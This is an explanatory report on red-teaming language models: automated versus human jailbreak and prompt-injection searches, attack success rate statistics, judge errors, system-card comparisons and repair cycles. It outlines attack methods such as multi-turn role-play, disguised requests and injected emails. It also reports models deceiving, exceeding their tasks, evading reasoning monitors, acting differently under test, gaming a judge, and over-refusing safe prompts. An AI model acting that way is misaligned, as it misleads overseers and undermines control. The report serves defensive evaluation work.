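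The researchers had to infer who had used automation from the number, timing and content of messages. They counted a user's work on a puzzle as "automated" if any of it was. Of the 347 cases in this group, 187 also included manual sessions. The study therefore mostly compares people who used programs with people who did not.

The 22-point gap also partly reflects persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual sessions averaged eight. Someone who stopped after five attempts at a puzzle would count as a manual failure. People able to write an attack program may also already be better at the puzzles. These problems make it impossible to tell how much of the gap came from automation itself.

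Still, persistence clearly helped with some puzzles. In one case, a chatbot guarded a hidden database table, and an automated session failed 613 times before a small change in wording worked. Few people would have continued that long by hand. Another user got a secret in 12 attempts by disguising the request as a word game. Manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but this doesn't show that people are faster on equally difficult puzzles, because people are unlikely to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in a minute.

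Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human ideas with automated searching. Their own figures do not obviously support this, since purely automated work succeeded 76.9% of the time and mixed work 63.1%. This is probably because many people changed methods after the first one failed, so the mixed group contained more of the difficult cases. Mulla and colleagues all work for Dreadnode, which runs Crucible, so they have a stake in the subject, but they are open about most of these biases.

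Nasr and colleagues compared people and a program more directly, giving both the same 29 scenarios in which an attacker had to hijack an agent, usually one with an added defence. Their program used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite earlier attacks and another model to score the results from 1 to 10. It also kept a collection of strong attacks that differed in length and content, which is another way to stop a search from settling on one trick too early.

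The program had one run of up to 800 queries per scenario, while hundreds of people might try the same scenario. It did much better when compared with individuals than with the whole group. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, the program in 69%, and the other two in fewer. Even this comparison is imperfect, because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

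The two studies are compatible. People with programs did better than people without them, and a large crowd did better than one run of a program. Neither study compared a skilled team using good tools with an equally expensive automated search, which is the choice developers face. The attacking model in the second study dates from 2025, and a stronger one might do as well as the crowd.

In the meantime, a developer would be wise to use both an automated search, which is cheap enough to run on every new version, and a crowd, which can look for what the search missed. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the program's attacks, which suggests that its strength lay in adapting known tricks to a particular defence. That is still very useful, since the search succeeded 75% of the time on GPT-5 Mini without added defences, where a standard fixed attack never succeeded.

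### Fooling the judge

An automated attacker learns to raise the judge's score, which it can sometimes do without breaking the target. In one experiment by Nasr and colleagues, the attacker had to make a model produce a particular phrase. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised the score but revealed almost nothing about the defence. The researchers checked their reported attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

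Beutel and colleagues warn of the same problem when language models act as judges. The attacker may find inputs that lead the target to give harmless answers that the judge mistakes for harmful ones. Narrow questions seem to help, since a judge is less likely to be wrong about whether a reply contains a certain link than about whether it is "unsafe". A second judge that the attacker never trained against would also catch some of these false successes.

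A judge can also miss real failures, which are harder to discover because people review only the replies it flags. Perez and colleagues suggest lowering the score at which the judge flags a reply. This catches more failures but gives people more false alarms to read. Lowering the score would do little to help a judge that doesn't understand the subject at all.

Microsoft found AI judges unreliable in medicine and weapons-related fields, and training an attacker against such a judge could make the problem worse. If the judge is poor at assessing chemistry, the attacker may earn high scores by getting the target to write confident nonsense. The red team's chemists would then have to read hundreds of answers that only appear dangerous, and the team might still have missed a short, correct one. For these subjects, it seems better to have experts score a small number of attacks first and check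 how often the judge's scores match theirs.

### Unrealistic tests

Automated tests can also focus on threats that the system hardly faces. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, point out that attacks on a banking chatbot should concern banking. A general attack program might use most of its attempts trying to get the chatbot to write violent stories, and never ask it about someone else's account.

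The attacker's powers may also be unrealistic. Google's tests place no limit on how many queries the attacker can send, and two of its methods use probabilities that Gemini's ordinary users never see. A real service might block an account after a few hundred suspicious requests, but attackers can spread their requests over several accounts or practise on a similar model. Labunets and colleagues also showed that outsiders could sometimes obtain a substitute for these probabilities. Generous assumptions are reasonable for testing whether a defence can fail, but not for estimating how often it will.

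### Tools that also help attackers

Anyone can download PyRIT, including people who want to attack Microsoft's customers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful tool can do more damage as well as more good. They released PyRIT so that other organisations could find weaknesses in their own systems. Nasr and colleagues likewise argue that keeping their attack methods secret would be more dangerous than publishing them, because developers would go on trusting defences that do not work.

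There is a good argument for publishing general methods such as PAIR and TAP. They are simple enough that a capable programmer could rebuild them from a description, so secrecy would mainly inconvenience small developers and academics. The argument is weaker for a trained attacker model or a collection of new triggers that work on a product in use. Those save a criminal the expensive part of the work, and the developer can use them for testing without releasing them.

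## What attack success rates show

The result of an automated attack or public contest is usually an attack success rate, which can be calculated in two ways. The rate per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeeded. The rate per scenario is the share of test scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios and succeeds ten times in total. Its success rate per attempt is 1%. The share of scenarios with at least one success could range from 10%, if all ten successes came in the same scenario, to 100%, if each scenario had one.

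Which rate matters more depends on the attacker. For a scammer who sends the same email to a million people, the rate per attempt determines how many become victims. A spy trying to get into one executive's inbox needs only one success, and earlier failures may do the spy almost no harm, so the rate per scenario is the better guide.

### From one attempt to many

The calculation for repeated prompts also works for repeated attacks. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is:

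1 − (1 − p)^k

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

A developer that cuts the attack success rate per attempt from 1% to 0.1% has made a real improvement, but an attacker can cancel it out by making ten times as many attempts. With an automated attack program, that may take little extra effort.

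The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from earlier attempts, which is wrong for an adaptive attacker. Suppose each of the first 50 attempts has a 1% chance of success. The attacker then works out what wording the filter misses, and each of the next 50 attempts has a 5% chance. The attacker has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in the 100 attempts. Someone who projected from the first 50 would have predicted 63%.

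The formula can also overestimate how often repeated attacks succeed. An attacker who sends 100 variations of one blocked trick has tested little more than one idea. Scenarios also differ in difficulty. If the success rate per attempt is 2% in half the scenarios and zero in the other half, the average is 1%, but 100 attempts at each scenario will succeed in only about 43% of them.

Results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which the blog Superalign reproduces, show how far off the formula can be. The target was an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface, running without additional safeguards. Prompt injections succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have reached 79% after eight attempts and been almost certain to succeed long before 200. Presumably the attacker could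 break some scenarios easily and others not at all.

With safeguards on, the attack success rate for 200 attempts fell from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 broken scenarios out of 14. If the test had only 14 scenarios, the apparent benefit of the safeguards is a difference of three scenarios.

### When no attack succeeds

If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be nearly 1%. Attempts with a 1% success rate would all fail about 5% of the time in a run of 300, so 1% is roughly the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. For n attempts with no successes, the upper limit is approximately 3/n, or 0.1% for 3,000 attempts.

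An upper limit of 1% per attempt is not very reassuring, because an attacker who succeeded at that rate would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in 100 attempts. To be 95% confident that the chance over those 100 attempts was no more than 5%, the red team would need to see about 5,800 attempts all fail.

The attempts also have to be independent. If testers wrote 30 attacks and sent each in ten nearly identical versions, they might learn little more than they would from 30 attempts. The upper limit would then be closer to 10%.

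Even a correctly calculated limit applies only to the kinds of attack the team tried. In Superalign's figures, attacks on Opus 4.6 as a coding agent with a restricted set of tools had a 0% success rate, even after 200 attempts and without safeguards. That is a good result against the attack program Anthropic used, but a different attacker might do better, as the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues did against GPT-5 Mini.

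### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Even a good AI judge makes mistakes. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents an automated jailbreak test whose AI judge was right 92% of the time. When one of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models did worse than its predecessor on a jailbreak test, the company investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader, but the rest seemed to be a real decline.

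A tester who knows how often the judge is wrong can correct for it. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and specificity is the share of failed attacks that it correctly marks as failures. The corrected rate is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity classifies 5% of attacks as successful. The true success rate is then (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or about 2.3%.

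The correction is this large because most of the replies the judge flags are harmless. In a set of 10,000 replies, about 230 are real successes, and the judge correctly flags 207 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the other 9,770, which adds 293 false alarms, for a total of 500 flagged replies.

When attacks rarely succeed, the judge's specificity affects the corrected rate much more than its sensitivity does. If the specificity in this example were 96%, the corrected rate would be 1.2%, and at 98% it would be 3.4%. Testers therefore need many hand-labelled examples to measure specificity precisely. If a judge wrongly flagged 6 of 200 harmless replies, its measured specificity would be 97%, but given the uncertainty in that measurement, the true success rate could be anywhere from zero to more than 4%.

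A single accuracy figure is not enough to correct a measured attack success rate for the judge's errors, because it combines false positives and false negatives. If the AVISE judge were right about 92% of successful attacks and 92% of failed ones, it would report an 8% success rate for a model that resisted every attack.

False alarms inflate per-scenario success rates even more. If a model resists every attack but the judge wrongly flags 3% of its replies at random, then after 100 attempts per scenario the judge will have flagged at least one reply in about 95% of scenarios. A red team that reports per-scenario rates should have people check the attack counted as a success in each scenario, or use a test whose outcome software can verify.

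### What the system cards report

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. The latest major releases date from November 2026 and are covered in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). The figures below are for earlier models.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers several kinds of attack. For jailbreaks, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity, and reported the share that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Attacker models such as GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red teamer, wrote the prompts. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, to test whether the model had also learned to resist unfamiliar attacks.

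A second jailbreak test used attackers that could adapt their approach over several turns. OpenAI reported the results by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. This strict measure is appropriate because a patient attacker can keep trying after a failure.

OpenAI also measured indirect prompt injection in two ways. In its own tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, counted per query, up from 96.23%. Gray Swan then tried 1,810 attacks selected from its competitions, which covered coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

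The number of attempts explains only part of the gap between 0.21% and 8.5%. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. Gray Swan's attacks were probably also harder to resist, since it had picked them from competition entries. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. The failure rate fell to about an eighteenth of its earlier level in OpenAI's own test, but only to about a third in Gray Swan's.

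In March 2026, VentureBeat singled out Anthropic for publishing numbers that made prompt injection a measurable security risk. Anthropic broke down its Opus 4.6 results by type of agent, number of attempts and safeguard settings. OpenAI now provides some of the same information by publishing attack budgets.

Adaptive prompt injections against a coding agent had a success rate of 0.41% with Claude Fable 5, released in June, down from 2.09% with Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's card as cited by Digital Applied (2026). The attacker had 200 attempts per scenario. From the headline figure alone, a reader can't tell whether 0.41% is a share of scenarios or of attempts. If it is a share of scenarios, 200 attempts almost never worked. If it is a share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

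Google's detailed figures on Gemini 2.5, in the paper by Shi and colleagues, measure the share of test conversations in which a single trigger worked. This differs from what OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures measure.

The table gives some of these results as attack success rates:

| Model | Attack | What the percentage counts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect prompt injections | Queries | 0.21% |
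| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's indirect prompt injections | Scenarios broken within 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreaks for help with hacking | Requests the model did not refuse | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with safeguards | Prompt injections against a computer-use agent | Success within 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | Best TAP trigger in an email | Test conversations | 53.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's two results of 8.5% are unrelated. The hacking figure comes from OpenAI's separate statement that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests. The table does not show that OpenAI's model is safer than Anthropic's or Google's, because the attacks, the number of attempts and the tasks all differ.

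### When a comparison is fair

The safest comparison is between two models in the same test, run at the same time. Even then, the choice of attacks can favour one of them. OpenAI warns that its older models did badly on the fixed jailbreak set partly because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat those models.

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of a large pool of prompts, and their failures are unrelated. If a tester keeps only the prompts that broke the first model, the first will fail on all of them, while the second may fail on only 5%. The second model then looks 20 times safer, although the two are equally robust. This selection bias remains even when the attacker played no part in training, if that attacker also targeted the older models.

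Removing easy prompts from a test raises a model's failure rate even though the model hasn't changed. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI filtered a set of jailbreaks to exclude those that all its models, including older ones, had consistently handled safely. This makes sense because prompts that every model handles safely don't help to compare models. But if a model fails on 20 of 1,000 prompts and the developer removes 800 that no model failed on, the model's failure rate rises from 2% to 10%.

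Test results also depend on the model's settings. In August 2026, OpenAI said it ran safety tests with models at their lowest reasoning setting, because most people use them that way, and capability tests at the highest. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives written safety instructions, than through a programming interface without them. A company that tested a model without such instructions would therefore report worse results than one that tested its finished product, even if both used the same attacks.

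Versions of the same model can have almost opposite refusal rates. SecureBio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, tested several versions that shared the same trained network but had different safeguards. One early version, which ran without the classifiers that normally screen biological requests, rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, while every version with full production safeguards refused them.

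Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark is the best candidate for a common test because OpenAI and Anthropic both use it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet seen on it, and in September it called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model on an external prompt injection benchmark. Readers could compare these models with GPT-6 Astra only if the companies used the same version of the benchmark, the same number of attempts and equivalent safeguards. Gray Swan could presumably run that comparison itself.

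Comparisons over time are also risky. OpenAI changes its policies, graders and test data, and advises readers not to compare scores directly with those in earlier system cards. It has dropped two older prompt injection tests because recent models scored too well on them. A chart of scores from several years of system cards could easily show progress or decline that came from changes in the tests.

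### How the team and its tools change the result

Bengio and colleagues write that the factors that can change the outcome of an exercise include the team's members, its instructions, the number of attack rounds and access to tools. Extra rounds and tools can both make a large difference. VentureBeat describes an independent test by the company Promptfoo in which jailbreaks of GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in conversations of several turns. Scale's comparison of six models used single messages, so it could not have detected a difference like this.

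OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks written by GPT-Red, but attacks succeeded more often when they arrived through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The 0.05% figure would therefore understate the risk for a company that planned to connect the model to its email.

Models' growing ability to recognise tests can also distort the results. If a model is more careful when it recognises a test, the measured attack success rate will be lower than the rate a real attacker would achieve. Running more attempts would not correct this, because the model might recognise all of them as tests.

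### "Silver bullet or security theater?"

Michael Feffer and four co-authors raised many of these problems in their 2024 paper *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude, along with the research literature and public comments to a US standards agency. They concluded that red teaming can be valuable, but that presenting it as the answer to every AI safety concern verges on security theatre.

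One complaint was that exercises had vague goals. Developers often asked testers to find "harmful" behaviour, hoping that a broad request would produce varied results, but testers with little time kept returning to whatever harm was easiest to produce. Developers have partly addressed this by defining exactly what counts as success, as in OpenAI's bounty for a biology jailbreak and Google's passport test. The complaint still applies to broader kinds of harmful content, since some of the instructions in Feffer's later review did not explain what "harmful" meant.

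Another complaint was that the findings depend on the team and its resources. In the six cases, crowdworkers had limited time and could use models only through a programming interface, while experts often had more time and sometimes had versions without safeguards. The two groups therefore found different risks. For automated attacks, reporting attempt budgets and whether the attacker helped train the model, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, largely answers this complaint. Human effort is harder to report this way, because a skilled chemist and an unmotivated student can do very different work in the same 100 hours.

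The third complaint, about the lack of reporting standards, holds up best today. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour, and developers usually disclosed costs for crowdworkers but not for experts. System cards now contain far more data, but each developer still chooses its own tests, units and settings, so a reader can learn a great deal about one model from a 319-page card and still be unable to compare it with a competitor's.

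Feffer and his co-authors found the six cases in their critique by searching public reports, and acknowledged that companies might do more in private. They also proposed a bank of questions for organisations to answer before, during and after an exercise. These include whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, how much time and computing power the testers had, and whether someone else could reproduce the work. Developers would make each success rate much easier to interpret by publishing their answers beside it.

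## From findings to fixes, before and after launch

A developer that knows how often an attack works still has to choose a repair, check that it holds and decide whether to launch.

### What happens to a finding

Suppose a red team sends a mail assistant the same malicious email 50 times, and in three cases the assistant forwards a private file to the attacker. The first step is triage, in which someone checks that the finding is new, works out which part of the system failed and assigns the problem to the engineers responsible for that part.

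When several protections overlap, it can be hard to tell which one failed. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave it unusual access. The company switched off some protections so that the testers could probe individual parts of the system, and let them read the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse.

Next, the engineers reproduce the failure. They need the same version of the model, with the same instructions, tools and settings, because changing any of these could stop the attack without fixing the flaw. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) notes that reproducing an incident and checking a fix are harder than they sound when a model's output varies from run to run, and that most teams do both by hand.

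The severity of a finding depends on the harm and on how easily an attacker could cause it. The leaked file would rank high, since anyone can send an email and the victim only has to use the assistant normally. The 6% success rate does little to lower the severity, because the attacker can send more emails.

After the repair, testers retry the original attack and variations on it. They also send ordinary requests to check that the assistant still forwards files when its owner asks. Confirming that the repair works takes more attempts than finding the problem did. The testers would need about 500 failed attacks in a row to be 95% confident that the repair had cut the success rate to a tenth of what it was.

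The last step is the release decision. At Google, expert reviewers decide before a launch whether the product needs more safeguards. One forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, and separate reviews cover the products built on them. Reviewers of the mail assistant might delay it or launch it without the ability to forward files.

### Patches, restrictions and retraining

Developers can repair a weakness in several places, and often need more than one repair.

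| Repair | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Patch ordinary software | Replace an outdated video component | Does nothing about weaknesses in the model |
| Restrict tools or data | Let a browser agent use only data related to its task | The product can do less |
| Require confirmation | Ask the user before making a payment | Users may approve without reading |
| Filter inputs or outputs | Check web pages for injected instructions | Misses some attacks and blocks some harmless material |
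| Change the model's instructions | Warn the model not to reveal private data | The model may ignore the warning or apply it too widely |
| Retrain the model | Show it attacks paired with safe responses | Failures become rarer but remain possible |

Google uses several of these safeguards in Chrome's agent. A classifier checks each page for injections, and a second model can block actions that don't match what the user wanted. The user also has to confirm sensitive actions, such as purchases and social media posts.

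A patch can often close a security flaw completely because ordinary software follows explicit instructions that engineers can find and change. In the video case from Microsoft's red team, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the service updated the outdated FFmpeg component to a secure version and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation limits the damage if someone finds another flaw of the same kind.

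Retraining a model adjusts its weights to make a harmful answer less likely, since there is no line of code to correct as there is with a software bug. The answer usually remains possible. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. The result doesn't establish how hard that prompt is to find, so retraining can still be worthwhile.

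Restricting an agent's tools can provide some of the certainty of a patch. An agent with no way to send email can't email a file to an attacker, even if it tries to follow an injected instruction to do so. It might still leak the file by other routes, so the restrictions have to cover those too.

Software repairs can also be fast. The law firm Burges Salmon describes two flaws that the US government's CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent. Under certain conditions, the flaws let an attacker control a session remotely and impersonate the user. CAISI's attack combined ordinary software flaws with agent hijacking and worked about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. Retraining and retesting a large model in that time would be much harder.

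Filters are harder to classify because many are models. Government testers at AISI and CAISI attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which screen conversations with Claude, and got past them using methods including disguised text and universal jailbreaks. In response, Anthropic changed the system's architecture and improved particular filters. A developer can replace a filter without retraining the main model, but it has to red team the new filter too.

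### Phi-3: repeated attack and repair

Microsoft used what it called a "break-fix" cycle on Phi-3, a family of language models, some small enough to run on a phone. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes the cycle's five stages, which the company repeated several times.

The training team first assembled examples of how to handle harmful requests. It trained the model on a mix of these and ordinary examples, then ran benchmarks to choose which versions the red team would attack. Microsoft then used the benchmark results and the red team's findings to identify weaknesses, and made new training data to address them.

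The red team worked independently of the training team. Its testers imitated users who asked directly for harmful content and users who tried known jailbreaks, simple encodings or a gradual approach over several messages. PyRIT automated much of the work, and the testers checked its scores by hand.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is a large improvement, but the red team's findings had also guided the training. If the models had trained on examples close to the test prompts, the figure would partly measure how well they had learned those examples. A fairer test would use a new team with new attacks.

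The models also refused many harmless requests. On XSTest, a benchmark of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that can look unsafe, Microsoft measured both kinds of refusal:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* presents Phi-3's wrongful refusals as part of a known trade-off, since models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. But Meta's Llama 3 refused slightly more of the unsafe prompts than Phi-3-medium and only about a fifth as many of the safe ones, so some of Phi-3's wrongful refusals were probably avoidable.

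The cycle started again when the product changed. Microsoft had tested the original Phi-3 models only in English, so it enlisted fluent speakers of other languages to attack the multilingual Phi-3.5-MoE. The model's ordinary refusals worked across languages, but a role-playing strategy spread over several messages made it produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages tested, including English. Microsoft hadn't overlooked this type of attack, since its earlier Phi-3 testing had also included multi-turn attacks.

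### What adversarial training did for Gemini

Adversarial training means training a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. For Gemini 2.5, Google used automated attackers to produce thousands of successful injections. The team then needed an example of the right response to each one, in which Gemini ignored the injection and did what the user had asked.

Shi and colleagues got these responses from a model by adding a warning about private data to its prompt. A separate classifier discarded any response that still followed the attacker's instructions. They then trained Gemini to give the remaining responses, and added reinforcement learning. They kept some tools out of the training data to test whether the resistance would carry over to them.

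The protection carried over, but unevenly. Old injections mostly failed, even on tools left out of training, but new ones often still got through, as the passport tests showed. Shi and colleagues also used the same attack methods in training and testing, so they could not measure protection against a different method.

They found no noticeable loss of usefulness, and the trained model scored 1392 on LMArena, a public leaderboard, level with other top models. This is good evidence against a large general decline, but a leaderboard might not show whether an agent had become too suspicious of ordinary email. If a colleague writes "please send the client the new address", for instance, the agent has to recognise when its user wants it to comply. A better test would give many such tasks to the same model with and without the training.

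Adding the warning to the prompt made a much larger difference when the attacker tried to steal a passport number through the calendar tool:

| Defence against the TAP attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 with a warning | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 with adversarial training and a warning | 6.2% |

This supports using several layers of defence, as Shi and colleagues argue, but the warning seems to have produced most of the effect in this test, and it takes far fewer resources than retraining. They caution that some users do want an assistant to share private information, and that the warning may suit their simple test too well.

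Developers can't count on a more capable model to solve the problem. Google had attacked successive versions of Gemini since early 2024 and did not see resistance to injection improve along with general ability. Versions better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better.

### Turning findings into tests

An update can bring back a weakness that engineers have fixed. Software teams guard against this with regression tests, which run automatically whenever the code changes. Microsoft released RAMPART in May 2026 to help developers do the same for AI agents.

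RAMPART is an open-source framework built on PyRIT. PyRIT mainly helps security researchers look for unknown weaknesses in a finished system, while RAMPART lets engineers write tests as they build an AI agent. An engineer describes an attack and what the agent must not do. RAMPART runs the attack on the agent, checks which tools the agent used and what changed as a result, and reports a pass or a failure. The team can then block an update that fails.

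For the mail assistant, the test would plant a malicious email in a test inbox, request a summary and check whether any file left the account. The engineers could add variations of the email and rerun them all after each change to the model, its instructions or its tools. If they later gave the assistant access to the user's calendar, they could add a test for malicious invitations in the same update.

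Because a model's outputs vary from run to run, RAMPART can repeat a test and require a minimum share of safe results. Microsoft's example is an action that must be safe in at least 80% of runs. That may be enough when a failure is a minor annoyance, but it would be a poor standard when a failure leaks private files. If an agent failed 20% of the time, an attacker with ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

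The number of runs matters too. If a team runs a test ten times and requires at least eight safe results, an agent that is safe only 70% of the time will still pass about 38% of the time. Teams should therefore set the threshold according to the severity of the harm, and run the most serious tests many more times.

When engineers turn a finding into a test, the test covers only the attacks its author included, so Microsoft's claim that the issue is then "permanently covered" is too optimistic. The experience with Gemini shows that a model can resist old attacks well and still be open to new ones. RAMPART's most mature tests deal with indirect prompt injection, so a team worried about how a chatbot treats distressed users would have to build much more itself.

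Some problems are found too late to fix easily. Microsoft traces the most expensive safety failures to early design decisions, such as giving an agent a tool without thinking through what could go wrong. The company released a second tool, Clarity, which gives engineers questions to answer about such decisions before they write code.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

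The decision was based on internal alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what its developer and users intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at working without human help.

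A model that can work alone for longer has more chances to exceed its instructions, so these failures mattered more than they would in a chatbot. They would also be hard to fix from outside the model. A filter can look for a forbidden recipe, but an agent that lies about finishing a job may write nothing that looks suspicious.

The decision shows that internal tests can lead a company to stop a major release despite strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It's hard to tell how often this happens, because companies have little reason to announce every model they abandon. OpenAI was also already selling GPT-6 Astra, which probably made the delay easier to accept.

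Cancelling a launch does not protect the company's staff and systems if employees keep using the model. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protections against misuse and misalignment after release.

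### Phased launches and monitoring

Releasing a product gradually can limit the harm from faults the developer has missed. Google expands its models and products in phases to allow time for safety work on different languages and regions. It also applies stricter protections to users under 18.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to different groups of users in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow within days. OpenAI kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. It had already slowed the release to add safety tests, after concluding that the model might reach the "critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model reached that level.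 A model at that level, given the right tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

A few days of limited access can reveal obvious problems, but probably not a failure that occurs once in a million conversations or a slow change in how people use the product. Trusted testers also differ from ordinary customers. A security professional is more likely to notice when an agent does something strange, but much less likely to ask it for advice about a breakup.

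After launch, Google combines automated monitoring with human review, drawing on usage logs, user feedback, social media and reports from trusted partners. These sources catch different problems. Logs can reveal one account sending hundreds of similar jailbreaks, and users can report an insulting answer that a filter missed. But users may never report a leaked file because they don't know their assistant leaked it.

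Monitoring can also fail. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra-class models could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where it had instructed them to try. But in the company's alignment tests, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

Outside testing after the launch produced a less favourable result. On 28 September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software the real target relies on. Both findings could be right, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still commit one dangerous kind of violation more often. OpenAI would need to add these attacks to its own tests before the next release.

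### Does repair make attacks more expensive?

Bullwinkel and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. One measure of that effort is the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025. AISI's testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would get each system to answer requests related to biological misuse. They found one for the earlier system in ten minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

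AISI attributes the 40-fold increase to extra layers of protection, including safety training, real-time monitoring and quicker repair of universal jailbreaks. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack in its joint contest with Gray Swan, which makes it more likely that the developers' safety work caused the increase. The increase comes from a comparison of only two systems, so it does not measure progress across the industry.

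The protection is also uneven. Developers have put much more work into stopping biological misuse than most other harms, and AISI often found jailbreaks for other requests much more easily. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's work, some providers' latest models took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours.

AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested, and this still appears to be a problem. The security vendor Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the attacks it received, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones.

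Seven hours of expert work is a serious obstacle for a curious teenager but a minor one for a criminal group. Expert time may also become a less useful measure, because in February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it without repeating the work until the developer blocks it, so a developer that blocks jailbreaks within a day gets more protection from the same seven hours than one that takes a month.

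Developers of open-weight models can't make this kind of repair, because they no longer control the copies people have downloaded. They can release a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and switch off any filters that came with it.
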